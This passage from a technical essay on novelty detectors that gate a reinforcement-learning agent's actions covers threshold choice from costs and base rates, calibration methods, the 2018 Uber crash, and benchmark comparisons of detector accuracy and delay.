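Caution cannot always rescue the agent either. In Liaw and Plaut's second result, every input lies at a distance of exactly T, the number of rounds, so a longer run also takes place in stranger territory. No algorithm can then guarantee sublinear regret:

1. Consider two possible reward functions. In the harsh one, r(x) = 1 − L·‖x‖. In the kind one, r(x) = 1 everywhere. Both satisfy the model's assumptions.
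2. Choose between them with a fair coin. Until the agent commits for the first time, it receives only zeros, so its decision to commit cannot depend on the coin.
3. If it ever commits, there is a 50% chance that the function is harsh and the commitment costs L·T − 1. The expected regret is at least (L·T − 1)/2.
4. If it never commits, there is a 50% chance that the function is kind and the agent gives up a reward of 1 in every round. The expected regret is at least T/2.
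5. An agent that sometimes commits and sometimes doesn't falls between these two cases, so its expected regret is at least the smaller of the two. Both grow in proportion to T, so for at least one of the two functions the agent's regret does too.

Liaw and Plaut's proof doesn't establish their conclusion that the best strategy in such surroundings is always to abstain. If we ignore the noise and set L = 0.1 and T = 1,000, an agent that commits once, looks at the reward and then chooses correctly has an expected regret of 49.5, while one that never commits has an expected regret of 500. With L = 10, the single test has an expected regret of about 5,000, and abstaining is much better. The proof shows that neither committing nor abstaining has a good guarantee. Which is worse depends on how fast losses grow with novelty, and an agent cannot find this out by abstaining.

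The growing distance is also essential, because a cautious algorithm that Liaw and Plaut propose achieves sublinear regret for any fixed distribution of inputs. They concede a related limitation of their model: no error in it is irreparable for every time horizon. A loss of 99 is about a tenth of the reward available in 1,000 rounds, but only about a hundredth of a per cent of the reward available in a million. They suggest modelling trap states instead. A robot stuck at the foot of the stairs from its first day loses the same share of its possible reward however long the run.

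This concession weakens the argument less than it seems to, because real machines have a fixed horizon. If the robot will be scrapped after five years, a loss that would take fifty years to recover is irreparable in practice. Later gains can also repair a loss only if the two are the same kind of thing. If the robot knocks someone down the stairs, delivering parcels on time doesn't make up for the injury, however long the robot keeps working.

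### If a miss were infinitely bad

Most novel states are harmless, and a policy that is wrong for a new situation often just achieves nothing. Plaut describes an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and continued to the right-hand wall. Reaching the wall without the coin is a neutral outcome in this game.

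Missing novel states can be a serious risk even if most of them are harmless. If one novel state in 1,000 is fatal under the robot's usual policy, and the detector misses 1,000 novel states over the robot's working life, the robot has a 37% chance of surviving them all.

If a designer treats every miss as infinitely bad, they have no way to choose between the robot's options. No detector has a miss rate of exactly zero, so the robot would never be allowed to move. It couldn't stand still either, since a stopped robot may block a fire door, and stalled Waymo cars held up an ambulance. Every option carries some chance of an infinite loss, so all the expected losses are infinite.

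Moldovan and Abbeel avoid this by letting the user set δ below 1. They point out that some very unlikely sequence of events can break almost any system, so requiring certainty would rule out almost everything. But the risk accumulates over repeated outings. A robot that returns from each outing with probability 0.99 has only a 37% chance of returning from 100 in a row.

Plaut and colleagues use the mentor as the standard instead. If the mentor would get through the whole run with probability 0.95 and the agent does so with probability 0.94, the agent has added one percentage point of risk, and the 5% that the mentor would have accepted does not count against it. This standard lets the agent act even when a task cannot be done without risk, and Plaut argues that a supervisor should decide when to take that risk. It also makes the agent's safety depend on the mentor's judgement, since an agent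 that perfectly matches a reckless mentor has no regret but will probably be destroyed.

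## Setting the threshold from costs, base rates and error limits

A designer who gives misses a large but finite cost can find the best threshold with a short calculation. The other inputs are the cost of a false alarm and an estimate of how often novel states occur.

### The cost rule

Let q be the probability that the present state is novel, given its novelty score. Write C_fa for the cost of a false alarm and C_miss for the cost of a miss. Closing the gate has an expected cost of (1 − q)·C_fa, because the state may be familiar after all. Leaving it open has an expected cost of q·C_miss. Closing is therefore cheaper when

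q > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss).

If the two errors are equally harmful, the robot should hold back when the state is more likely novel than familiar. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the robot should hold back when q, the probability that the state is novel, exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

A novelty score is not a probability, so the designer has to convert it. Let π be the base rate, f_N(n) the density of score n among novel states and f_F(n) its density among familiar ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of novelty are π/(1 − π) times f_N(n)/f_F(n), and the gate should close when

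f_N(n)/f_F(n) > (C_fa/C_miss) · (1 − π)/π.

The left side is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as common the score is among novel states as among familiar ones. The right side grows as false alarms become more harmful relative to misses and as novelty becomes rarer. At a base rate of 1%, (1 − π)/π is 99. If the two errors are equally harmful, a score must be at least 99 times as common among novel states as among familiar ones before it is worthwhile for the agent to hold back.

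Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive a rule of this form for classifiers that can decline to answer. They also assign a loss to correct rejections, because holding back has a downside even when the state is novel. C_miss is therefore the extra loss from acting in a novel state rather than holding back, averaged over harmless and fatal cases.

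### A worked example

Suppose the delivery robot's novelty scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 in familiar states and mean 2 in novel ones, both with a standard deviation of 1, and 1% of states are novel. The likelihood ratio is then e^(2n − 2), and the gate should close when

n > 1 + ½·ln(99·C_fa/C_miss).

The last column of the table assumes that a tenth of misses are fatal.

| C_miss / C_fa | Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Chance of disaster in 10,000 steps |
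|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.30 | 0.05% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 56% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 16% | 16% | 79% |
| 1,000 | −0.16 | 56% | 1.6% | 14% |
| 10,000 | −1.31 | 90% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

When both kinds of error count equally, the gate with the lowest expected loss misses nine in ten novel states. A score of 3 is 55 times as common among novel states as among familiar ones, but familiar states are 99 times as numerous, so a state with that score is probably familiar.

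When a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls below the average score of a familiar state. Before the robot reads any sensor, it has a 1% chance of being somewhere novel. That is ten times the cut-off of 0.1%, so the robot halts unless the score is low enough to bring the probability below the cut-off. Over 10,000 steps it halts about 5,600 times in familiar states and 98 times in novel ones, or 57 false alarms for every justified halt. It still misses one or two of the 100 novel states, and the small risks from these misses add up to a 14% chance of disaster.

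The base rate matters as much as the costs. If only one state in 10,000 is novel and a miss still costs 1,000 times as much, the threshold rises to 2.15. The gate then misses 56% of novel states, but the robot meets so few of them that the chance of disaster is about 5%. The base rate also changes over time. It is high in a new building, low in a familiar one, and jumps when builders arrive. A threshold that suited the robot's tenth week would be too high once the builders had started work.

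A better detector can reduce both errors. Suppose the robot averages four independent readings. The averages vary half as much as single readings, so the two kinds of state are four standard deviations apart instead of two. If a miss is still 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm and the base rate is still 1%, false alarms fall from 56% to 8% and misses from 1.6% to 0.5%. *Removable Defects* (2026), a paper on when a system should pass a task on to someone else, points out that the cost of detection grows only with the logarithm of 1 divided by the miss rate. Each tenfold cut in misses therefore takes roughly the same number of extra readings. This holds only if the readings are independent, which four camera frames of a landing that looks like a corridor are not, because they all contain the same misleading evidence.

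### Chow's rule and risks in familiar places

Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Under Chow's rule, the machine answers only if the expected loss from answering is below the loss from rejecting the character. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two classes. If the loss from a rejection is 0.2 times the loss from a mistake, the machine outputs yes when the probability of yes exceeds 0.8, outputs no when it is below 0.2, and otherwise declines to answer. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore give the same output. A novelty gate's decision likewise depends only on which side of the cut-off q lies.

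Chow's rule balances mistakes against rejections for the kinds of input the machine was built to handle. It does not control misses, because it leaves novel inputs out altogether. Franc and colleagues show that it is a special case of their own rule, with π = 0. In the notation used here, their full rule opens the gate when

r(s) + C_miss · π/(1 − π) · f_N/f_F < C_fa,

where r(s) is the expected loss from the policy's own errors if state s is familiar. At a stair landing that the robot knows well, the likelihood ratio is close to zero, but the risk from random exploratory actions makes r(s) high, so the gate stays closed. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) likewise combines Chow's rule with a comparison of densities.

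Franc and colleagues compared scores on synthetic data, requiring a classifier to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of novel ones. The error rate on accepted familiar inputs was 13.3% with a score that combined the two terms, compared with 14.3% for the best single score.

Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that it no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A policy's estimate of its own success is likely to be least accurate in novel states, where it has no data. *Removable Defects* cites a proof that, for an actor with limited abilities, a cut-off on its own confidence is not the best rule for deciding when to hold back, and concludes that the detector has to be a separate function.

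### Capping one error

A designer who cannot quantify the costs can use the Neyman–Pearson approach, which caps one error rate and minimizes the other. It requires neither costs nor a base rate, and the likelihood ratio is again the best score. In the robot example, capping the miss rate at 1% puts the threshold at −0.33 and gives a false-alarm rate of 63%. Capping the false-alarm rate at 1% puts the threshold at 2.33 and gives a miss rate of 63%.

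It may be impossible to meet caps on both errors at once. In this example, no threshold keeps both below 15%. A detector can avoid this problem if it may also answer "unknown". The detector in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) has this option, and uses a robot's costs to judge whether conditions have changed. Looser error limits led to fewer "unknown" answers. For safety-critical work, the paper considers a setting that allows at most 10% misses but up to 90% false alarms. A gate would still have to open or close when the answer was "unknown".

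Some designers instead cap the amount of human help. *CHILD* (2026), a system for detecting unfamiliar cases in medical diagnosis, lets physicians review at most a fixed percentage of cases. If a technician could attend to 5% of the robot's steps, the threshold would be 1.70 and the gate would miss 38% of novel states, regardless of how dangerous those misses were.

### Calibrating on familiar states

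Designers usually have many familiar states to work with and few or no novel ones. Conformal calibration uses the familiar states to limit false alarms:

1. Take m familiar states that played no part in building the detector, and compute their novelty scores.
2. Choose the highest acceptable false alarm rate, α.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold to the score in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

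With 99 states and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. A new familiar state is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is at most 5%. The scores do not have to follow a bell curve, but the new state must be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order in which they came carries no information. A designer who calibrates by day breaks this condition if the robot works at night. With 99 states, α cannot be below 1%, and a limit of 0.05% requires at least 1,999 states.

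Many detectors similarly use a plain percentile. Chen, Yoon and Shao (2020), in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, call a road image novel if its score is above the 99th percentile of training scores, a figure they took from earlier work. In their experiments, the scores of familiar and novel images were so far apart that the exact threshold made no difference.

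A percentile from a few thousand states gives little information about a score that occurs once in a million steps. Extreme-value theory can help because, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three families of distribution. The designer fits one of these to the highest scores from familiar states and extrapolates to rarer scores.

Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, tried this on a simulated cart that balances a pole among moving balls. They recorded 64 measurements over 3,000 normal runs and fitted a Weibull distribution, one of the three families, to the 100 most extreme values of each. They compared this with a version that fitted a bell curve to each measurement and ignored anything within three standard deviations of the mean. In 28% of trials with new kinds of ball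 and 23% of trials with new ball movements, the bell-curve version raised an alarm before anything had changed, while the Weibull version never did. Boult and colleagues explain that many of the measurements do not follow a bell curve. Even if all 64 did and were independent, at least one would be more than three standard deviations from its mean in about 16% of steps.

The extreme-value detector found every new kind of ball and every new movement, but only 3% of changes in how objects related to each other and 1% of changes in how they interacted. Those changes hardly affected the cart's performance, so missing them did little harm. But the detector was fitted only to normal runs, so nothing in the method ensured that the changes it missed would be harmless.

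### Novel states cannot be sampled in advance

Calibrating on familiar states sets the false alarm rate but leaves the miss rate unknown. In the robot example, a 5% false alarm rate gives a threshold of 1.64. The gate then misses 74% of novel states if their scores centre on 1, 36% if they centre on 2, and 9% if they centre on 3. The designer cannot tell which case applies from the familiar states, because they are the same in all three.

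Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) report in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* that thresholds chosen to accept 95% of familiar inputs missed between 60% and 96% of novel ones on a standard image benchmark.

Designers could collect some examples of novelty and tune the threshold on those. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 monitors that try to catch an image classifier's mistakes. They tested each monitor against nine threats, including unfamiliar classes, blurred images and deliberate attacks. The thresholds worked best when tuned on the same threat used in the test. Without examples of that threat, adding the other eight did not reliably help. The best threshold from ordinary images alone did better on one overall measure and equally well on another. In one example they examined, the mixed threats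 spread the scores so widely that one tuning method set the threshold too low and the other set it too high.

Vishwakarma and colleagues measure misses after deployment instead. Their system starts with a threshold so low that a human expert labels every input. The expert then labels everything the detector flags and a random share p of what it passes. The system weights each miss in the random sample by 1/p, so the estimated miss rate is correct on average. It then raises the threshold as far as it can while keeping a statistical upper limit on the miss rate below 5%. *ASAT* (2025) extends this method by also updating the novelty score, because no single score works for all kinds of novel input.

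This method controls misses directly, but it needs many labels when novelty is rare. The proven bound on the time until the system can safely pass any inputs includes the term ln(4/δ)/π², where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With π = 1% and δ = 5%, that term alone is about 44,000 inputs. The guarantee also assumes that the mix of novel inputs stays the same. If a new kind appears, misses can exceed the limit until the expert has labelled enough examples of it. For the robot, somebody would also have to check the sampled states before it acted, because labelling a state after a fall can't prevent that fall.

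### Gates with two thresholds

When the novelty score hovers around the threshold, a gate can open and close repeatedly. If the score alternates between 0.9 and 1.1 and the threshold is 1, the robot halts at every other step. A gate with hysteresis avoids this by using two thresholds. It closes when the score rises above the upper one and reopens only when the score falls below the lower one. With thresholds of 1 and 0.6, the robot halts once and waits until the score drops below 0.6.

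Which error increases depends on where the designer sets the thresholds. Keeping the closing threshold at the value set by the cost rule and adding a lower one for reopening produces more false alarms but no more misses. Raising the closing threshold instead stops the flicker but produces more misses.

Xiao Li, in *RSCA*, tested a gate that hands control from a quick learned policy to a slower planner when an ensemble of models disagrees. Although Li calls the mechanism hysteresis, it smooths the signal around a single threshold:

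αₜ = 0.9·αₜ₋₁ + 0.1·σ(k(U − τ)).

Here U is the disagreement, τ the threshold, k a constant and σ a function that maps its input to the range from 0 to 1. The planner acts with probability αₜ. In a pole-balancing task with very noisy observations, smoothing cut switches between the two controllers from 25.1 to 1.0 per episode.

The smoothing also delayed the response to real changes. When Li raised gravity in steps from 9.8 to 15 m/s², the smoothed gate failed in 20% of episodes at 15 m/s², while the unsmoothed gate failed in none. The formula explains the delay. If the disagreement suddenly pushes σ from 0 to 1, αₜ is only 0.41 after five steps and passes one half only at the seventh. Until then, the policy that no longer works still takes most of the actions. Li suggests smoothing less when disagreement jumps, and leaves a true two-threshold gate to future work.

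The planner also kept control for some time after gravity returned to normal. Li first attributed this partly to the smoothing, but in a later test, 82% of the effect was attributed to old data in the agent's memory. The effect in that test was much smaller, at most 0.06 compared with 0.65 in the main experiment, so its cause remains unclear.

### Pricing a catastrophe

Franc and colleagues note that the costs are hard to set because they are often in different units. The costs for the robot include a technician's minutes, late parcels and a possible injury.

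A designer can work out part of the ratio between the loss from a miss and the loss from a false alarm. The robot loses 1.80 in reward when it calls the technician. With 1,000 deliveries left at 0.60 each, it loses 600 in a fatal fall. If a tenth of misses are fatal, the average loss from a miss is 60, or 33 times the loss from a false alarm, and the threshold is 1.54. If each fatal fall also does harm equivalent to 15,000 units of reward, the average loss from a miss is 1,560, the ratio is 867 and the threshold is −0.08. Nearly all of this loss comes from the estimate of harm, which is the least certain number. If the ratio is wrong by a factor of ten, the threshold moves by 1.15, enough to change a false alarm rate of 56% to 16% or 90%.

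A designer can also run the calculation in reverse to find how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm for a given threshold to be best. In the robot example, the 99th percentile of familiar scores is the best threshold only if a miss is about seven times as bad as a false alarm. A designer who copies that percentile from earlier work implicitly values the average miss at 21 deliveries, which is too low near a stairway.

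*Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions* (2025) raises the penalty for calling an unsafe sample safe until the classifier makes no such error on its training data. With 5,792 labelled samples, this happened at a penalty of 6.92, and the paper uses that value because any higher one would add needless caution. The value reflects how far the safe and unsafe samples overlap, not how bad an accident would be. The classifier could also still miss unsafe samples in new data. If 1,000 of the training samples were unsafe, the true miss rate on similar data could be as high as 0.3%.

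The loss from a miss also depends on how long the robot still has to work. With 100 deliveries left instead of 1,000, a fatal fall means only 60 in lost reward, and the threshold rises from 1.54 to 2.70. If the designer also counts the 15,000 units of harm, the threshold hardly changes. So the robot may become less cautious towards the end of its working life only if it endangers nothing but itself. Plaut and colleagues' threshold also shrinks as the planned run gets longer.

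Reversibility makes a larger difference. If a miss in a flat corridor wastes only 30 steps, the loss of 0.30 is smaller than the loss from calling the technician, and the threshold rises to 4.19. The designer could mark the stairwells on a map and use −0.08 near them and 4.19 elsewhere. The robot would then drive past the trolley and still halt at the landing, which no single threshold allowed. But the designer has to know in advance where mistakes are irreversible, which is seldom possible for places nobody has foreseen.

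An agent might estimate reversibility for itself. Mittag and colleagues tested a signal that compares how likely a transition is forwards and in reverse, and found that it did not improve novelty detection. Such a signal could still help to decide how heavily to weigh a miss. *Removable Defects* calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and argues that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold when the stakes rise.

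How much harm a false alarm does depends on the fallback. *Performance and Resilience of Cyber-Physical Control Systems with Reactive Attack Mitigation* (2019) studies control systems that switch to a substitute signal when they detect an attack. If the substitute is perfect, false alarms do no harm at any threshold, so the operator can set a low one. But false alarms at the lowest threshold do more harm than misses at a high one when the substitute is poor. A better fallback therefore allows a lower threshold.

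### The smoke detector principle

Evolution seems to have produced a similar trade-off. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, considers defences such as pain, vomiting, cough and anxiety. Each is usually much less harmful than failing to respond to a real danger, so when danger is uncertain, a well-regulated body should produce many false alarms, just as people accept a smoke detector that goes off when they burn the toast. Nesse describes the principle as a special case of signal detection theory. He adds that better information allows fewer false alarms without any loss of safety, as the robot's four readings did.

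The argument shows that a high false alarm rate can be optimal, but it doesn't establish which rate is. It also assumes that alarms keep their effect. Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms can train operators to disregard alerts. If the technician gets used to letting the robot continue because there are 57 false alarms for every real one, a correct alarm no longer protects it. Designers may also respond to frequent false alarms by weakening the system's reaction to alarms.

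### The 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report describes a deliberate delay in the car's emergency response, which Uber had introduced to limit the effects of false alarms. Designers of an exploration gate face the same choice between needless reactions and late ones.

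The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", its label for unknown objects. After each change it ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path. It also treated unknown objects as stationary and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's way. The car was therefore less cautious about objects the software could not identify.

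The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, at 43 mph. It then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the human operator, while it checked the hazard and gave her time to take over. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms might otherwise have caused extreme manoeuvres. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. After the one-second delay, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because its design ruled out hard braking once a collision was unavoidable. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

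The recorded speeds give a rough estimate of how the delay affected the speed at impact. If the car had braked at the software's limit of 7 m/s² as soon as it detected the emergency, it would have reached the woman at about 18 mph. The same braking after the delay would have slowed it only to about 37 mph. Real brakes take time to reach full force, so the first figure is too low.

The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are to be expected. It objected to combining the suppression with a rule against braking to soften an unavoidable crash, which removed a layer of protection, and it criticised Uber's poor oversight of its operators. False alarms were a legitimate concern because sudden braking can also cause accidents. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents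 involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car, although the report does not link them to false alarms. But the delay relied on an attentive operator as the fallback, and the operator was not watching the road that night.

After the crash, Uber removed the suppression and allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph and had made many other changes to the software. In a simulation of the crash, the new software correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. At that distance, braking at about a third of the old limit would have been enough to stop the car.

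## How often novelty detectors err in reinforcement learning

The delivery robot's thresholds came from invented bell curves. To measure how real detectors err, researchers inject faults into simulated tasks, where they know exactly when conditions stopped being normal. In two large comparisons from 2026, the best detectors caught some sensor faults almost at once but missed other changes for hundreds of steps. At a realistic base rate, even the best of them would raise more than a dozen false alarms for each correct alarm.

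### Measures of error

Most papers call the false alarm rate the false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of novel states that the detector catches, or 1 minus the miss rate. Both rates depend on the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUROC equals the probability that a random novel state scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Despite an AUROC of 0.92, the delivery robot's detector misses 36% of novel states at a false alarm rate of 5%.

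Two detectors with the same AUROC can suit opposite purposes. Suppose detector A scores a tenth of novel states as less novel than every familiar state, while detector B scores a tenth of familiar states as more novel than every novel state. Both rank all other pairs of novel and familiar states correctly.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False alarm rate when it catches 95% of novel states | 100% | 10% |
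| Miss rate when it may raise 5% false alarms | 10% | 100% |

Near a stairway, a designer would want detector B, which can catch every novel state with false alarms in a tenth of familiar ones. Detector A can catch every novel state only by flagging every familiar state too. The AUROC doesn't show this difference because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no designer would use when misses are dangerous.

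The problem is milder in real detectors. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested a detector on an image classifier that had learned ten kinds of animals and vehicles. On pictures of house numbers, its AUROC was 0.90, but with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it missed 51% of them. At the same threshold, it missed only 4% of another set of unfamiliar images. "Positive" means novel here, but they also found that some papers use it to mean familiar. "False positives at 95% true positives" can therefore refer to either the second or the third row of the table above.

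Some papers also report the AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision against the true-positive rate. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, so it depends on the base rate. An uninformative detector has an AUPRC of about 0.5 when half the test states are novel and 0.01 when one in a hundred is. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show that the AUPRC is not generally better than the AUROC when novel cases are rare, although many researchers prefer it then. The AUPRC can give too much weight to improvements in groups where positives are common. For a robot, it could give more weight to better detection on a busy building site than at a stairway where something changes once a year.

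Neither area measures detection delay, the number of steps between the start of a change and the first alarm.

### Nine faults in a lunar lander

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues published in July 2026, applies eight detectors to LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that an agent lands by firing its engines. The detectors learn from 30 normal flights. The researchers then inject one of nine faults at step 166 of a 500-step flight, with 20 flights per fault. They add five of the faults to recordings of normal flights and apply the other four during the flight, which also changes the craft's path.

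For each fault, the table gives the results of the detector with the highest AUROC. A delay of 334 steps, the maximum, means that the detector never raised an alarm.

| Fault | AUROC | False alarm rate when catching 95% of faulty steps | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the sensors | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Sensors dropping to zero | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
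| All readings shifting to a new range | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Every movement scaled up | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Engine control stuck | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Movements scaled up gradually | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Readings arriving late | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Movements scaled up only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The first four faults produce readings that look wrong, and the detectors hardly ever confuse them with normal flight. Late readings and the engine-dependent fault remain hard to detect because each reading looks plausible by itself.

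The scaled movements and the stuck control have nearly the same AUROC, but the stuck control has three times the false alarm rate and, because of the thresholds, a shorter delay. The best detector for scaled movements, PEDM, predicts the next state with several models and uses the smallest error among their sampled predictions as its score. Its alarm threshold was the highest score in a set of normal flights, so it rarely gave false alarms but also raised no alarm for most of the faulty steps. A detector based on summary statistics of recent readings had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.899, but raised the alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM.

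These results are also for large faults. PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 when every movement was 2.2 times its normal size, but only 0.608, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, when movements were 15% too large.

### Scores that rise by themselves

Earlier tests usually compared a detector's scores before and after the fault within the same episode. This works only if the scores would have stayed level without the fault, but they often rise during a normal episode, for example because a landing is harder to predict than a descent. A detector that only counted steps would get a perfect AUROC of 1 in such a test, because every step after the fault has a higher number than every step before it.

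Mittag and colleagues therefore use a matched-time comparison. They pair each faulty flight with a normal flight that has the same random seed, then compare the two flights' scores at each step after the fault begins. The step counter would now score 0.5, since it gives both flights the same number at the same step.

The correction changed the ranking. The average AUROC of one detector, which estimates how quickly neighbouring trajectories move apart, fell from 0.90 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. This detector still scored 0.81 on normal flights when steps after 166 were labelled as faulty, although nothing had happened. PEDM's average fell less, from 0.94 to 0.87.

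*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) still uses the older comparison, labelling the steps before noise is injected as normal and those after it as novel. Its detector reduces each window of readings to two statistics, the mean and how closely the last reading resembles the others. The paper reports AUROCs of up to 0.96 on a pole-balancing task. Because the novel steps all come later, some of that figure could come from drift. Drift may contribute little, since a later check found no significant drift in DEXTER, the detector that DEEDEE simplifies. Without normal twins, nobody can separate the effect of drift from that of the noise.

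Even with matched twins, a fault that acts during the flight soon puts the two craft on different paths, so a detector gets credit for responding to where the fault has taken the agent. The best detector for the stuck control measured only how unusual the craft's position and motion were. It detected the consequences of the fault rather than the fault itself, which may be too late for a gate meant to prevent those consequences.

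### Fifteen detectors in six environments

In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues extended the comparison to fifteen detectors and six environments: the lander, a swinging two-link arm, three simulated running bodies and a simple version of the video game Breakout. They trained ten agents for each environment so that a detector's result would not depend on one agent's behavior. They fixed the severity of each fault before running any detector.

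The researchers' own method, ACTI, had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. The gap was wider in the false alarm rate when catching 95% of faulty steps, which was 12.8% for ACTI and 22.0% for PEDM. ACTI scores each transition by comparing how likely it is forwards and in reverse. Since the reverse half did not improve detection, the researchers recommend ACTI-Forward, a simpler version without it, which raised the alarm about two steps sooner.

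The new protocol also showed a smaller gain from giving the models the agent's action. In their pilot, which used a single agent and the old within-episode comparison, this information raised the AUROC by 0.09. With matched twins and ten agents per environment, it raised the AUROC by 0.01.

The high averages cover only four kinds of fault: noise, sensor dropout, shifted readings and stuck controls. The researchers excluded the other five because they could not vary the strength of each one regularly in every one of the six environments. The two hardest faults from the July benchmark failed this requirement in four environments each, so they don't lower the averages. Where the researchers could test late readings, ACTI's AUROC was about 0.68. For action-dependent faults, it ranged from 0.63 on the swinging arm to 0.89 in Breakout.

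### How many alarms are real

In the matched-time tests, half of the scores come from faulty steps. A deployed agent meets novelty much less often. Suppose 1% of its steps are novel and its detector matches ACTI's average, catching 95% of novel steps with false alarms on 12.8% of familiar ones. In 10,000 steps:

- 100 steps are novel, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 9,900 steps are familiar, and the detector raises false alarms on about 1,267 of them.
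- Of the 1,362 alarms, 95 are real, or about 7%.

At a base rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. At a base rate of 1%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 12.8% to just under 1%, without an increase in misses, for half of the alarms to be real.

Thirteen false alarms for each real one may still be acceptable if a miss is hundreds of times as harmful as a false alarm, provided that people keep responding. There would also be fewer interruptions than false alarms, because ACTI averages its score over 20 steps and neighbouring false alarms will often belong to one episode of caution. However, the 12.8% is an average over separate tests, and the researchers chose each test's threshold after they knew how the faulty steps had scored. A gate in real use may do worse, because it needs a single threshold for all kinds of novelty, chosen in advance.

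The study also tested thresholds that a designer could set in practice. For nearly all detectors, it set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from normal episodes, which produced false alarms on about 5% of normal steps, as intended. If 1% of steps were novel, only 17% of alarms would be real, even for a detector that caught every novel step at that threshold.

### Delay as a temporary miss

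Until the first alarm, the gate stays open and the agent acts in changed conditions under its old policy. Each of those steps is a miss, even if the detector later catches the change. These early misses barely lower AUROC. If a fault lasts 333 steps and a detector can't distinguish it from normal operation for the first six but does so perfectly afterwards, its AUROC is about 0.99. Yet a robot three steps from the stairs could reach them before the detector responds.

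With thresholds set on normal episodes, the delays in the November study varied far more than the AUROCs did:

| Detector | AUROC | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 11 |
| Error of a single prediction model | 0.911 | 12 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 13 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 46 |
| DEXTER with a running total | 0.900 | 132 |
| Running total of deviations (CUSUM) | 0.740 | 183 |

PEDM and DEXTER have almost the same AUROC, but DEXTER takes nearly four times as long to detect a change. If each step in the changed environment carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, an agent has a 10% chance of a catastrophe within 11 steps and a 37% chance within 46.

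A detector can also have a short delay by chance. One that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would go off within about 20 steps of a fault on average. Delays therefore mean little without the false alarm rate.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced DEXTER, argued that disturbances to real machines such as drones are often correlated over time, and that detectors should accumulate evidence instead of judging each step alone. In the November results, adding a running total to DEXTER almost tripled its delay, although part of the increase may come from a stricter threshold, which also lowered its false alarm rate to 4.2%.

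Averaging similarly delays alarms most for subtle changes. Suppose the score is normally 1, the threshold is 1.5, and the detector uses the average of the last 20 scores. If a fault raises the score to 3, each faulty step adds 0.1 to the average, and the alarm sounds on the sixth step. If the fault raises the score to 12, the alarm sounds on the first. In ACTI's tests at medium severity, averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 compared with no averaging, but it also raised the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

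Whether that is worthwhile depends on how quickly harm can occur. On a slippery floor, the agent may skid a few more times in four more steps, but the steadier score then prevents many later errors. At the top of a stairway, the agent may fall before it can benefit from the steadier score.

### A bound without a tuned threshold

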